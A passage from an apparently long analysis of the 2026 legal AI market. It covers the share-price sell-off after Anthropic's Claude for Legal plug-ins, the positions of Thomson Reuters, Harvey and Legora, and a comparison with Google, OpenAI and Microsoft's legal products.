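| RELX | Owner of LexisNexis, Westlaw's main competitor | 14% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Legal and other professional information | 13% |
| Omnicom | Advertising | 11.2% |
| FactSet | Financial data | 10.5% |
| Morningstar | Investment research | 9% |

Reuters reported during trading that Thomson Reuters shares had fallen nearly 18%. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed* gives 16%, and Goodman gives about 15%.

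These shares had been falling for some time. Thomson Reuters lost about 22% in 2025 and was down 33% for 2026 by that Tuesday. If it fell 18% that day, it had already lost about 18% since New Year, more than half of its loss for the year to date. RELX had lost almost half its value since its peak in February 2025. Morningstar traces investors' worries about AI's effect on these companies to the summer of 2025.

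### Why a modest plug-in moved prices

A share price depends on the earnings investors expect over many years, so it can fall before a company loses any customers. Morgan Stanley analysts told clients that most investors they had spoken to doubted Thomson Reuters could keep its legal business growing at the same rate while competing with specialised AI tools.

Jonathan McMullan, an analyst at the investment firm Schroders, told Reuters that these companies were losing their "visibility premium", the extra amount investors pay for predictable earnings. For example, investors who feel sure that a company will keep earning $100 million a year might value it at 25 times that amount, or $2.5 billion. If they become less sure and will pay only 20 times, its value falls by a fifth, to $2 billion, even though its earnings haven't changed.

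McMullan also pointed to how software companies charge. Many sell a subscription for each user, so a legal department that needed eight lawyers instead of ten would also need two fewer subscriptions, even if it kept using the same software.

Critics thought the reaction made little sense. Artificial Lawyer's *Claude Crash Impact on Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis is Irrational* (2026) argued that the plug-in mostly did plain contract review, while the big publishers' strength is the legal data they have collected and organised over decades. Morningstar also noted that the plug-in did no legal research, and left its estimates of the companies' value unchanged.

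The share price falls were large compared with the companies' profits from legal work, based on Morningstar's profit figures. Legal work brings in only 10% to 13% of operating profit at RELX and Wolters Kluwer. RELX's shares fell 14%, although losing all of its legal profit would have reduced its operating profit by at most 13%. Thomson Reuters makes 45% of its operating profit from legal work, so the 16% fall in its shares is equivalent to losing more than a third of its legal profit.

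This comparison assumes that only the legal business was at risk. Anthropic released plug-ins for finance and marketing on the same day, and investors may have feared for those businesses too. Morningstar also had a stake in the argument, since its own shares also fell.

The critics were probably right that Westlaw was safe from a contract review tool. But Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* explains that the threat was mainly to Thomson Reuters' software for automating legal tasks, which had become a major focus for growth. The company expected to spend more than $200 million on generative AI in both 2025 and 2026. Investors could reasonably expect less growth from the automation software without expecting anyone to cancel Westlaw.

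Artificial Lawyer expected simple contract review tools to be hurt most. These are often called "wrappers" because they add little to the general AI model inside them. Most of the companies that make them aren't publicly traded, so share prices can't show whether the prediction was right.

### Share prices after the sell-off

Anthropic announced partnerships with Harvey, LegalZoom and Intapp on 24 February. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Makes Next AI Push with Harvey, LegalZoom and Intapp* (2026), Anthropic avoided another sell-off by signalling that it would work alongside existing software.

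Around the same time, Thomson Reuters announced that CoCounsel had reached one million users, and its shares rose 11%, their largest one-day gain since 2009. David Wong, the company's chief product officer, credits that announcement for the gain in *Legal AI is splitting in two* (Wong, 2026). He also says Anthropic made its own announcement within hours, so the news that Anthropic wanted partners may have helped too. The gain only partly reversed an earlier fall, which Wong puts at more than 30%. A share that falls 30% and then rises 11% is still 22% below where it started.

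Killacky (2026), in *The Claude Crash and Its Lasting Impact*, followed the shares of four of the companies until 6 May and found that only LegalZoom's had kept falling after the February crash. They fell 34%, from $10.22 to $6.71, although LegalZoom had been an Anthropic partner since February. Killacky attributes the fall to the plug-in, which automates the standard documents LegalZoom sells. Claude without the plug-in seems a likelier substitute, because a person who wants a simple contract has no playbook for the plug-in to apply.

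The much larger May release doesn't seem to have caused a second crash. Bloomberg Government, two days after the launch, and Global Legal Post's *Anthropic extends legal reach with launch of 12 Claude practice area plugins* both mentioned the February falls but no new ones. By then investors had known for three months that Anthropic was interested in law, and the announcement named Thomson Reuters as a partner.

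RELX shares rose in July after it reported higher revenue and profit for the first half of the year, according to dpa-AFX's *RELX H1 Results Climb, Confirms FY26 Outlook; Stock Gains* (2026). Thomson Reuters shares have been less steady, reaching $123.60 on 22 October after a 5.2% rise reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Thomson Reuters (TRI) Surges 5.2% After Hours, Adding $2.8 Billion* (2026). They opened at $111.63 on 4 November, the day after the company's quarterly results, and climbed to $118.78 that day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Thomson Reuters Surges 6.4% in a Single Session to $118.78* (2026) found no confirmed reason for the November jump. Share price movements like these are weak evidence about competition from Claude.

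### Thomson Reuters: Claude on both sides

Thomson Reuters rebuilt CoCounsel early in 2026 with the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. It showed the new version at Anthropic's February event, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Claude for Legal arrives, and the legal AI stack gets re-segmented overnight*. Since May, Claude has also been able to call CoCounsel through a connector.

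One research question can therefore pass through Claude twice, first inside CoCounsel and again when the lawyer's own Claude turns CoCounsel's report into an answer. The law firm pays Thomson Reuters for CoCounsel and Anthropic for Claude. Thomson Reuters presumably also pays Anthropic for the Claude model inside CoCounsel.

Joel Hron, Thomson Reuters' chief technology officer, thinks which program the lawyer opens first matters much less than whether the answer is accurate, rests on authoritative sources and can be defended. "In legal, the control point isn't where work starts," he told Artificial Lawyer, in an interview that ComplexDiscovery quotes.

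Hron's argument is strongest for questions only Westlaw can answer well. But easier questions go to whichever program a lawyer opens first. If Claude answers seven questions out of ten from CourtListener and the firm's own files, the firm will use CoCounsel for only three. It may still need CoCounsel for those three, but it has a reason to ask for a lower price when it renews the contract.

Thomson Reuters has also developed its own AI model, Thomson, which it describes as purpose-built for legal, tax and regulatory work (Thomson Reuters, 2026). Investing.com's *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for $40 million* puts the cost at $40 million, which is less than a fifth of the company's expected yearly spending on generative AI. The company is discussing commercial uses of the model with customers. If Thomson can take over some of CoCounsel's work, Thomson Reuters will depend less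 on Anthropic.

### Harvey: customer, partner and competitor

Harvey's product is an AI assistant for lawyers, so it overlaps with Claude for Legal much more than Westlaw does. Harvey's chief executive, Winston Weinberg, took part in the May launch. In a statement published by Anthropic, he said Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 90.9% on Harvey's BigLaw Bench, the best result of any Claude model. He also told Artificial Lawyer that he and his co-founder had long expected to compete with the model companies and were "prepared to compete".

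The table shows what each company holds when a lawyer uses its connector.

| | Thomson Reuters | Harvey |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Has the CoCounsel contract, but the lawyer works in Anthropic's program | Has the Harvey contract, but the lawyer works in Anthropic's program |
| Data | Keeps Westlaw and Practical Law, and sends Claude only a report | Works with the firm's documents and keeps lawyers' saved preferences, but owns no database like Westlaw |
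| Revenue | Receives subscriptions and uses Anthropic's technology to provide the service | Receives subscriptions and spreads its work over models from several companies |

Harvey has less to withhold from Anthropic, but it can change models more easily. It also builds on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Harvey sends each task to the cheapest model that can do it well, Stanciuc reports in *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* (2026). For example, it might use a small model to pull dates out of 200 leases and an expensive one to draft a memo on the risky ones.

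Harvey has also released its own model, Tenet. Harvey started with Kimi K3, a freely available model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and trained it further for legal work. Weinberg plans to spend part of Harvey's latest funding on later versions of Tenet.

Anthropic's plug-ins run on Claude when lawyers use them in Cowork, so lawyers can't switch to another company's model without leaving the program. Switching is useful because the best model for a given legal task changes often. Gemini, for example, did much better than Claude in Vals AI's November test. But Harvey has to pay Anthropic whenever it uses Claude, while Anthropic can offer its own legal tools to existing subscribers at no extra charge.

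### Specialised products or one general tool

Chris Audet, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Bloomberg Government that the market needs both general models and the specialised products built on them. But he said many clients were asking which of the two to invest in next.

Tommie Tavares-Ferreira of Lawtrades called the May release a clear win for company legal departments that are short of money. One subscription helps them with many tasks for which they might otherwise buy separate products. She compared it to a Swiss army knife, which is "great until you need to slice a steak", suggesting that it is less suited to specialized work.

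Zach Posner, co-founder of The LegalTech Fund, expects the most familiar and easiest product to win. He thinks Anthropic might get 80% of the way to being a proper legal technology provider, but he doubts that a company serving many industries will give the last 20% enough attention. Posner invests in legal technology, so he has a financial interest in being right. But Anthropic's customers have asked for simpler setup and easier collaboration, which gives his view some support.

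The best models still fail most of the tasks in Harvey's benchmark because they miss a few requirements. Specialised companies can't fix this just by using the same models, so they have to add better sources, checks or instructions. OpenAI did this with Astra for Law, which scored much higher on legal research than the ordinary model. The higher score supports Posner's view that such additions are valuable, though OpenAI's work on them is evidence against his view that a general AI company won't bother to make them.

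Rudy DeFelice, who advises corporate legal teams at the consulting firm Harbor, sees Claude moving "from backroom to front room". Lawyers used to reach Claude through legal software companies' products, and now they can work in it directly. He said Claude obviously overlaps with several companies that build on it, and he expects the overlap to grow.

Mark Pike of Anthropic told Bloomberg Government that partners would benefit, calling the launch "a better together story". He pointed to the connectors and to other companies' freedom to build on the plug-ins. His claim is plausible for some partners. Definely, for example, does a narrow job for which Anthropic has no plug-in, and its connector makes that service available to every lawyer who uses Claude. Harvey also gains a new way to reach customers, but those customers already have a cheaper assistant in Claude.

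Companies that host evidence for lawsuits are closer to Definely's position. Relativity, Everlaw and Consilio store the documents, which Claude can read through connectors. ComplexDiscovery expects more trouble for companies that sell only an AI tool for reviewing evidence, because lawyers can now have Claude do that review directly on the hosting platform.

Wong distinguishes tasks that require legal authority, such as researching an unsettled question or checking an agreement against a statute, from those that don't, such as comparing a contract with a playbook. He argued in March that Claude's legal plug-in handled the second kind very well, and that this put Harvey and Legora under pressure from both Anthropic and publishers such as his employer.

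Wong's distinction is useful, but he wrote before Anthropic added CourtListener and other sources of case law in May. Claude can now do part of the work he reserved for companies with authoritative sources. Contract review also belongs only partly to the second kind, because Claude needs a legal source to check whether the law allows what the playbook requires.

### Can a customer take its playbook elsewhere?

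A customer that spends months teaching a plug-in its preferences may find it hard to leave Claude. ComplexDiscovery argues that such a customer is building up knowledge "inside the model", which deepens its dependence on Claude.

That description is inaccurate, because the setup interview doesn't change the model. Claude saves the answers in the practice profile, a text file that a company can open in any word processor and give to another AI model. If a company writes in its profile that it accepts a liability cap of six months' fees, ChatGPT or Harvey can read that sentence as easily as Claude can.

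Most of the other parts can move too, since the skills are open-source text files and other AI programs that support MCP can use the same connectors. Checking that everything still works is harder. If a company moves its NDA review to another model, the new model may follow the same instructions differently, particularly where they conflict, and may break a rule that Claude usually followed. The company would have to run its old agreements through the new system and compare the results. Its staff would also need to reconnect the document systems, set up the weekly checks again, get the security department to approve the new supplier and learn a different program.

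Most of these difficulties come with any change of office software. The most valuable part of the setup is the company's decisions about what it will accept in a contract, which belong to the company wherever it stores them. A department can protect itself by keeping its own dated copy of the profile and a set of old contracts with correct answers for testing.

Harvey also saves lawyers' preferences. Its memory panel can record, for instance, that a lawyer likes numbered lists or wants issues coloured by priority. A firm choosing between the two products should ask Harvey whether it can export those preferences in a form another program can read.

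Anthropic's choice of plain text makes it easier for customers to switch to Claude from its competitors, as well as to leave Claude. A company with a written playbook can attach it to Claude and try a review the same day, while still paying for another product.

### Growth since the May release

Harvey and Legora, which Wong described as squeezed, have grown quickly since. They measure that growth mainly by annual recurring revenue, the amount their current subscriptions would bring in over a year.

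| | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey's valuation | $11 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Harvey's customers | 1,300 | More than 3,000 |
| Harvey's annual recurring revenue | About $200 million | More than $400 million |
| Legora's valuation | $5.6 billion | $8.8 billion |

Harvey raised $550 million in September. *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that its customers include 80% of the top 100 law firms; a Harvey representative had put the share at two thirds in May. Revenue was running at $350 million a year in August, according to *Harvey raises at a $15.5bn valuation* (Dina, 2026), and had passed $400 million a month later.

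The number of customers has grown slightly faster than revenue. On these rounded figures, the average customer paid about $150,000 a year in March and about $130,000 in September. The newer customers may be smaller or may have started with fewer users. Price cuts in response to Claude would also lower the average, but Harvey's figures don't show which explanation is right.

Legora also raised $550 million in October, at a valuation of $8.8 billion. In August it was reportedly seeking a valuation above $10 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legora is reportedly chasing a $10bn valuation*). *Swedish legal AI firm Legora raises $550M led by Atreides at $8.8B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports annual recurring revenue above $200 million and more than 140,000 users at over 2,400 organisations.

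Company legal departments made up more than 40% of Legora's new customers in the third quarter. Anthropic's first legal plug-in was aimed at these departments, and they have the most to gain from Commercial Legal, but many evidently still saw a reason to buy a specialised product. Legora's revenue works out at roughly $1,400 per user a year, about six times the price of Claude Pro, though a law firm would normally need a more expensive Claude plan.

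Some large firms buy several products. If 80 of the top 100 firms use Harvey, only 20 don't. Legora counts more than half of the top 50, or at least 26 firms, as customers. If both companies use the same ranking, at least six firms must use both products, and some may also have Claude. This fits Audet's view that the products can coexist, at least while firms are experimenting.

Established publishers have kept growing. Thomson Reuters (2026) reported legal revenue of $788 million for the third quarter, up 9% from $721 million a year earlier. Its adjusted earnings per share rose to $0.81 but missed analysts' forecasts, according to Baystreet.ca's *Thomson Reuters’ Financial Results Miss Wall Street Targets*. Operating profit fell 22%, mainly because the company had made a large one-off gain from selling an investment in 2025.

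RELX's revenue grew by 7% in the first nine months of 2026, excluding effects such as acquisitions, and the company confirmed its forecast for the year, according to dpa-AFX's *RELX PLC 9-month Underlying Revenue Rises; Confirms FY26 Outlook* (2026). That figure covers the whole group, and the legal business earns so little of RELX's profit that LexisNexis could do badly without much effect on the total.

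These results count against the worst fears of February, but they come too early to rule them out. Subscriptions and other recurring sales make up 88% of Thomson Reuters' revenue, and business software contracts often last a year or more. A firm that renewed CoCounsel or signed up for Harvey in April 2026, just before the May release, may not have to decide whether to renew until spring 2027, when it will have had a year to find out how much of the work Claude can do.

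The results also come from large companies with valuable data or plenty of money. Small makers of contract review tools, which Artificial Lawyer thought most at risk, rarely publish their revenue, so if Claude is taking their customers, the first public signs will probably be closures and cheap takeovers.

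## Rival legal products from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft

Google, OpenAI and Microsoft each launched a legal product within about five months of Claude for Legal. All four products follow essentially the same model, according to Ambrogi's *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (2026). They offer ready-made instructions for legal tasks and links to software lawyers already use, so lawyers can do more of their work in one program. They differ mainly in how they find the law, how they edit contracts and who may use them.

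### Google: legal skills on a cloud platform

Google Cloud, which sells computing services to businesses, announced Gemini Enterprise for Legal on 25 August 2026. The product adds legal skills and connectors to Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI platform for organisations. It began as a preview, and Google Cloud (2026) listed the law firms Cleary, Freshfields, Weil, and Williams & Connolly among its first customers. Google Cloud did not announce a price.

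Many of Gemini's legal skills match Anthropic's plug-ins. Gemini can compare a supplier contract or NDA with a playbook, follow new regulations, and help a company answer people who ask for their personal data. For those requests, it gathers the person's data from the company's systems. Another skill helps lawyers ask a court to keep documents secret. Gemini marks the sensitive passages and a lawyer confirms them, but the lawyer also has to look for passages Gemini missed, because those would become public.

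Google also offers to build a playbook from a company's old agreements, whereas Anthropic's setup interview uses signed contracts only to check the lawyer's own answers. Google's method should suit a company with a large archive and no written positions, but a lawyer still has to decide which old terms belong in the playbook.

Gemini connects to CourtListener, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis for legal research. LexisNexis wasn't among the six research sources in Anthropic's May release. Free Law Project's *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise* (2026) says the CourtListener connection gives legal teams original records "instead of an AI model's best guess". As with Claude's connections, this is true only when the model uses the connection and reads the records correctly.

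Google says client data, prompts and answers stay inside the customer's private area of its cloud, and that it never trains its base models on customer data. It also says playbooks and client files stay there "permanently". That is hard to reconcile with the connectors, because Gemini has to send a query to search an outside database, and a detailed query can reveal facts about a client. Whichever AI product a firm uses, it needs to check the data terms of each company it connects to.

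Gemini also follows a firm's ethical walls, the barriers that keep one client's files from lawyers who act for another. If the document system blocks a lawyer from a case's files, Gemini can't open them for that lawyer either. Claude's document connectors have the same limit.

Google's partners include Accenture, Deloitte and KPMG, which suggests that it expects many customers to want help setting up the product. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise for Legal* (2026) lists another partner, Valtech, which offers to turn companies' AI plans into working systems. According to UC Today, Google's advantage may lie in its cloud infrastructure, its existing business customers, and its ability to combine tools, data and controls in one place. A two-lawyer practice that doesn't use Google Cloud would benefit much less from these strengths.

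### OpenAI: a search index of US law

OpenAI set up a legal business under Jason Boehmig, a co-founder of the contract software company Ironclad, according to Legal IT Insider's *OpenAI launches legal vertical with hire of Ironclad co-founder*. On 17 September, OpenAI released Astra for Law, a version of GPT-6 Astra with a legal search index.

OpenAI has a search index, a prepared catalogue that lets software find relevant text quickly. It covers US cases, statutes, regulations, court rules and administrative decisions at more than 230 million web addresses, Riley reported, and the company adds sources daily. CourtListener supplies the case law.

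OpenAI has its own index, so it can offer legal research without lawyers having to find and connect a database. It can also adjust the search and the model together, for example by changing which passages of a long decision the model sees. In OpenAI's tests, Astra for Law found 24% more of the expected cases than the ordinary model did with web search.

The 230 million figure counts web addresses rather than cases. One decision can appear at several addresses, and one address can hold a long statute, so the figure can't be compared directly with Descrybe's total of more than 300 million legal records, reported in LawSites' *Descrybe Brings Verified Legal Research to ChatGPT* (2026). Descrybe's ChatGPT plug-in overlaps with the index, since both cover cases, statutes and regulations. Descrybe's records also show how later courts have treated a decision.

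The cases in OpenAI's index come from CourtListener, so the index probably has the same gaps in state court decisions. Claude users who connect CourtListener can search much the same case law, so OpenAI's advantage is more likely to come from the statutes and regulations it has added and from how well its search finds the right passage.

At launch, only selected law firms could use Astra for Law, through ChatGPT and OpenAI's agent, Codex. Taylor (2026) reported in *OpenAI introduces law-specific AI tool, Astra for Law* that it was available only in the United States, with other countries to follow. OpenAI also promised a version that software companies could build into their own products. It named Harvey and Legora as customers for that version but gave no date or price.

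OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices for the ordinary model starting at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which gives a rough idea of the running costs. A token is a piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. At those prices, reading a 15,000-word contract once would cost about 20 cents, and writing a 1,500-word memo about 10 cents. Research costs far more, over $10 per question in Vals AI's test, because the model reads many documents and works through the problem in stages.

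For contracts, OpenAI offers ChatGPT for Word, which it released to all users on the day it launched Astra for Law. OpenAI's engineers also build tools for individual firms. The one they built for Sullivan & Cromwell uses the firm's playbooks and selected past agreements to propose redlines for a new deal. Anthropic's setup interview lets a lawyer do some of the same tailoring without an engineer. A custom tool can fit a firm more closely, but OpenAI is unlikely to send engineers to a small practice.

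OpenAI's strongest promise about client data is zero data retention, under which it doesn't keep a customer's prompts and answers after processing them. A court then can't demand those records from OpenAI, whereas Anthropic had to produce Claude records in the *Concord* lawsuit. But the promise covered only eligible firms using OpenAI's programming interface, and Astra for Law wasn't yet available through that interface at launch.

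Firms using ChatGPT Enterprise got a weaker protection. By default, OpenAI staff don't review their conversations, which limits who reads them but doesn't delete them. OpenAI is also working with Latham & Watkins on ethical walls and on how to apply clients' instructions about their information.

### Microsoft: edits inside Word

Microsoft had been testing a contract review tool, Legal Agent, since April. Staff who joined from the legal AI company Robin AI were reportedly central to it (Artificial Lawyer, *Microsoft Launches Its Own Legal Agent For Word*). On 15 October, Microsoft released Copilot for Legal, a larger product that includes the tool, to Copilot customers worldwide. Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant for Word, Outlook and its other office programs. Microsoft announced no separate price for the legal skills.

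Copilot for Legal has more than 20 skills, and its most distinctive feature is how it handles contract edits. According to *Legal Agent for Microsoft Word for Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the preview version first mapped the document's lists, tables, formatting and existing tracked changes. The AI model then proposed a change, and a separate rule-based program worked out how to apply it. This reduced cost and delay because the model didn't have to write every revision itself.

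If the model proposes changing "three" to "twelve" in the liability cap, for example, the other program inserts the change without disturbing the clause numbers or another lawyer's edits. This makes editing errors in the redline less likely, but it doesn't improve the model's legal decisions.

Copilot can also work across many files in Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft product separate from Claude Cowork. A lawyer can have it list the deadlines in a set of contracts, work out which terms still apply after several amendments, or turn a meeting record into formal minutes. *What's New in Microsoft Copilot* (Microsoft, 2026) describes automations that run such tasks on a schedule. A company could use them for weekly renewal checks like those of Anthropic's Renewal Watcher.

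For research, Microsoft relies on other companies' databases, including Bloomberg Law, Trellis, Descrybe and Legal Data Hunter. Its launch list included HighQ, Thomson Reuters' software for managing documents and client work, but not CourtListener or Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel. Lawyers researching US cases in Copilot therefore have to start with one of the other sources.

Copilot can draw on a firm's agreements, emails, meetings and case files, so it can find client information outside the open document. In a notice about the preview, Microsoft (2026) told administrators that they could not turn off the legal tool separately. They controlled access by deciding whether to join the preview and who received a Copilot licence. If the full release works the same way, a firm that wants only its contract lawyers to use the legal skills would have to withhold Copilot from everyone else.

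Early use was light. More than 1,800 people tried the preview over six months and generated nearly 100,000 edits, an average of at most about 55 each, or roughly two a week. A single long contract can need more than that. Clyde & Co, the only law firm that Microsoft named as a customer, reported that nearly 90% of its people use Copilot. That figure includes use for emails, meetings and other office work, so it is weak evidence that they use the legal skills.

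### Anthropic's ready-made tools

On 28 October, thirteen days after Microsoft's launch, Anthropic added a gallery of ready-made tools, which it calls artifacts, to Claude for Legal. Each is an interactive page, such as a table or tracker, with an example already filled in. A lawyer can ask Claude to adapt the example, then add the team's own documents and connectors.

The citation check and the contract comparison board cover work that the May plug-ins also did. The "jurisdiction survey matrix" differs more from them. A company can ask whether non-compete clauses are enforceable in each state where it has staff, and Claude produces a table that marks each state yes, no or conditional and links each answer to the law behind it. The links help a lawyer check the table, but Claude still needs a good source for each state, and a neat table can make a poorly supported answer look as reliable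 as the rest.

Two other tools help run a legal department. One gathers a team's open cases from letters, emails and spreadsheets and shows who is responsible for each, what comes next and which deadlines are close. The other answers colleagues' routine questions using guidance the lawyers have approved and sends the rest to the right lawyer. The colleague can then see whether the answer is on time.

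Anthropic reported requests for simpler setup and easier collaboration, and both point to weaknesses in the May design. A department that installed Commercial, Employment and Privacy Legal had to complete three setup interviews. These take an hour at most, but someone has to know the company's position on dozens of points before seeing a useful result. The filled-in examples let users see a useful result before working out those positions.

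The plug-ins also suit a lawyer working alone. The lawyer types a command and gets back a memo or a redline, and colleagues see it only if the lawyer sends it to them. A team can open a shared board, and Anthropic also lets the team share it with clients, with settings that support ethical walls.

A company using the new tools still has to decide which terms it will accept, because the contract board needs a playbook. If the playbook sets a liability cap of twelve months' fees and gives no fallback, Claude can mark a three-month cap as a deviation but can't tell the lawyer whether six months would be acceptable. The plug-ins' setup interview covers such details. Anthropic still offers the plug-ins, so a legal department can start with the board and complete the interview once it knows what is missing.

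Anthropic has added more than 60 legal connectors since May. Among them, Bloomberg Law fills part of the gap in research, and Filevine manages law firms' cases. Others overlap with Anthropic's own tools. Ivo reviews contracts, as Commercial Legal does, and Patlytics does patent work, as IP Legal does in part. Anthropic evidently would rather offer these competitors inside Claude than have lawyers leave Claude to use them.

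### The four products compared

The table gives the terms of access at launch and includes Anthropic's October additions.

| | Claude for Legal | Gemini Enterprise for Legal | Astra for Law | Copilot for Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch in 2026 | 12 May | 25 August | 17 September | 15 October |
| Who could use it | Any paying Claude customer | Preview customers | Selected firms in the US | Copilot customers worldwide |
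| Price | No separate price; Claude Pro costs $20 a month | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| Legal research | Outside databases, including CourtListener, CoCounsel and Bloomberg Law | Outside databases, including CourtListener, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters | OpenAI's own index, with cases from CourtListener, and plug-ins | Outside databases, including Bloomberg Law and Trellis |
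| Contracts | Compares them with a playbook and proposes tracked changes in Word | Compares them with a playbook, which it can build from old agreements | Works in Word; OpenAI builds custom tools for some firms | Compares them with a playbook; Word applies the edits |
| Client data | No training by default on Team and Enterprise plans; Enterprise customers set how long Anthropic keeps data | No training of base models; data stays in the customer's private cloud area | No retention for eligible firms on the programming interface; no human review of ChatGPT Enterprise by default | Draws on the customer's documents, emails, meetings and case files |
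| Distinctive choice | Instructions published as open files | Legal tools on a cloud platform with central controls | A legal search index | Editing built into Word |

Anthropic publishes its instructions, which makes them easier to check. Anyone can find the conflicting rules for renewal deadlines in the Commercial Legal plug-in, or the wrong citation for California law, and a firm can correct them in its own copy. OpenAI supplies its legal instructions as part of Astra for Law, so a firm judges them mainly by the answers they produce.

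Openness also helps Anthropic's rivals. Microsoft planned to let people create their own skills in Copilot's chat by describing them in ordinary language, starting in November. A Copilot customer could turn Anthropic's method for sorting NDAs into such a skill without paying for Claude.

Anthropic relies on outside databases, so it does not have to collect legal materials and keep them up to date, and its customers can choose a source that suits their practice. OpenAI's users all start from the same index, but two people who ask Claude the same question can get answers of very different quality, depending on what they have connected.

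Even so, OpenAI still relies on the Free Law Project for case law, as do Claude and Gemini. The nonprofit's *Artificial Intelligence* confirms this for the Google and OpenAI products. Three of the four products can therefore draw on the same collection of US cases, and a decision missing from it could be missing from all three. A lawyer who repeats a failed search in another of the three may learn nothing new.

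Microsoft has a strong position in Word, but Claude has also worked there since April and ChatGPT since September. Both can show a lawyer an edit beside the original text. Ambrogi argues that Microsoft's advantage is that lawyers already use Word, so they don't have to switch applications. A firm with Copilot also doesn't have to vet or pay a second supplier.

### Why the same partners appear everywhere

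Harvey, Thomson Reuters, iManage, NetDocuments, Everlaw and Relativity work with all four platforms. At least nine of the eleven companies and services that Google listed as connectors also connect to Claude. OpenAI didn't publish a full list of its 26 launch partners, but Ambrogi's *Yesterday Came OpenAI’s Launch Into Legal* (2026) includes a partial list, and many of those names also appear in Anthropic's release.

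One reason is that the Model Context Protocol works with both Claude and ChatGPT (Free Law Project, *Double API Access to CourtListener*, 2026), so adding another connection takes little work. If 25 legal software companies each built a separate link to four AI products, they would need 100 links. With a shared standard, each company builds one connection and each AI product adds support once, for a total of 29 pieces of work. The actual reduction in work is smaller because each platform has its own sign-in and approval process. Relativity (2026) used the protocol to connect to Google's product and also uses it for ChatGPT.

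Software companies also have to support the AI platforms their customers use. Freshfields is developing legal agents with Anthropic and has a multi-year partnership with Google. A document system that worked with only one of them would be less useful to such a firm. Being on every platform also protects a software company if one AI company raises its prices or releases a competing tool.

A vendor may offer different services on different platforms. Thomson Reuters offers CoCounsel inside Claude and HighQ inside Copilot. It was adding HighQ to ChatGPT in September and had only previewed a CoCounsel connector there. A firm choosing a platform for research needs to ask which Thomson Reuters product it would get and whether its subscription covers it.

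If most legal software works with every platform, customers have little reason to choose a platform for its connectors. Joel Hron of Thomson Reuters told Riley that "the value is not in connectivity alone" and pointed to trusted content, context and controls. His company sells all three, but the overlap between the partner lists supports his point about connectivity.

That leaves model quality as one area of competition. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (2026) argues that legal AI has limited use on its own until it is dependable enough, and then becomes far more powerful. A legal department that expects several bad reviews in every hundred NDAs has to reread them all, because it doesn't know which ones are wrong. If mistakes become rare enough, it can check a sample instead. A small improvement near that point could save more time than a large one earlier. But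 a lead in quality may not last. In Vals AI's November research ranking, the best Gemini and Claude models were one question apart.

Many buyers may choose a product because they can get access to it or are already the vendor's customers. Clyde & Co plans to give everyone at the firm a premium Copilot licence, so any other AI subscription would have to do the legal work noticeably better to justify its cost. Google has a similar advantage with companies that already keep their data in its cloud. Anthropic has no word processor or large cloud business, but in May it let any lawyer with a $20 subscription start the same day. Google began with a preview and OpenAI with selected firms.
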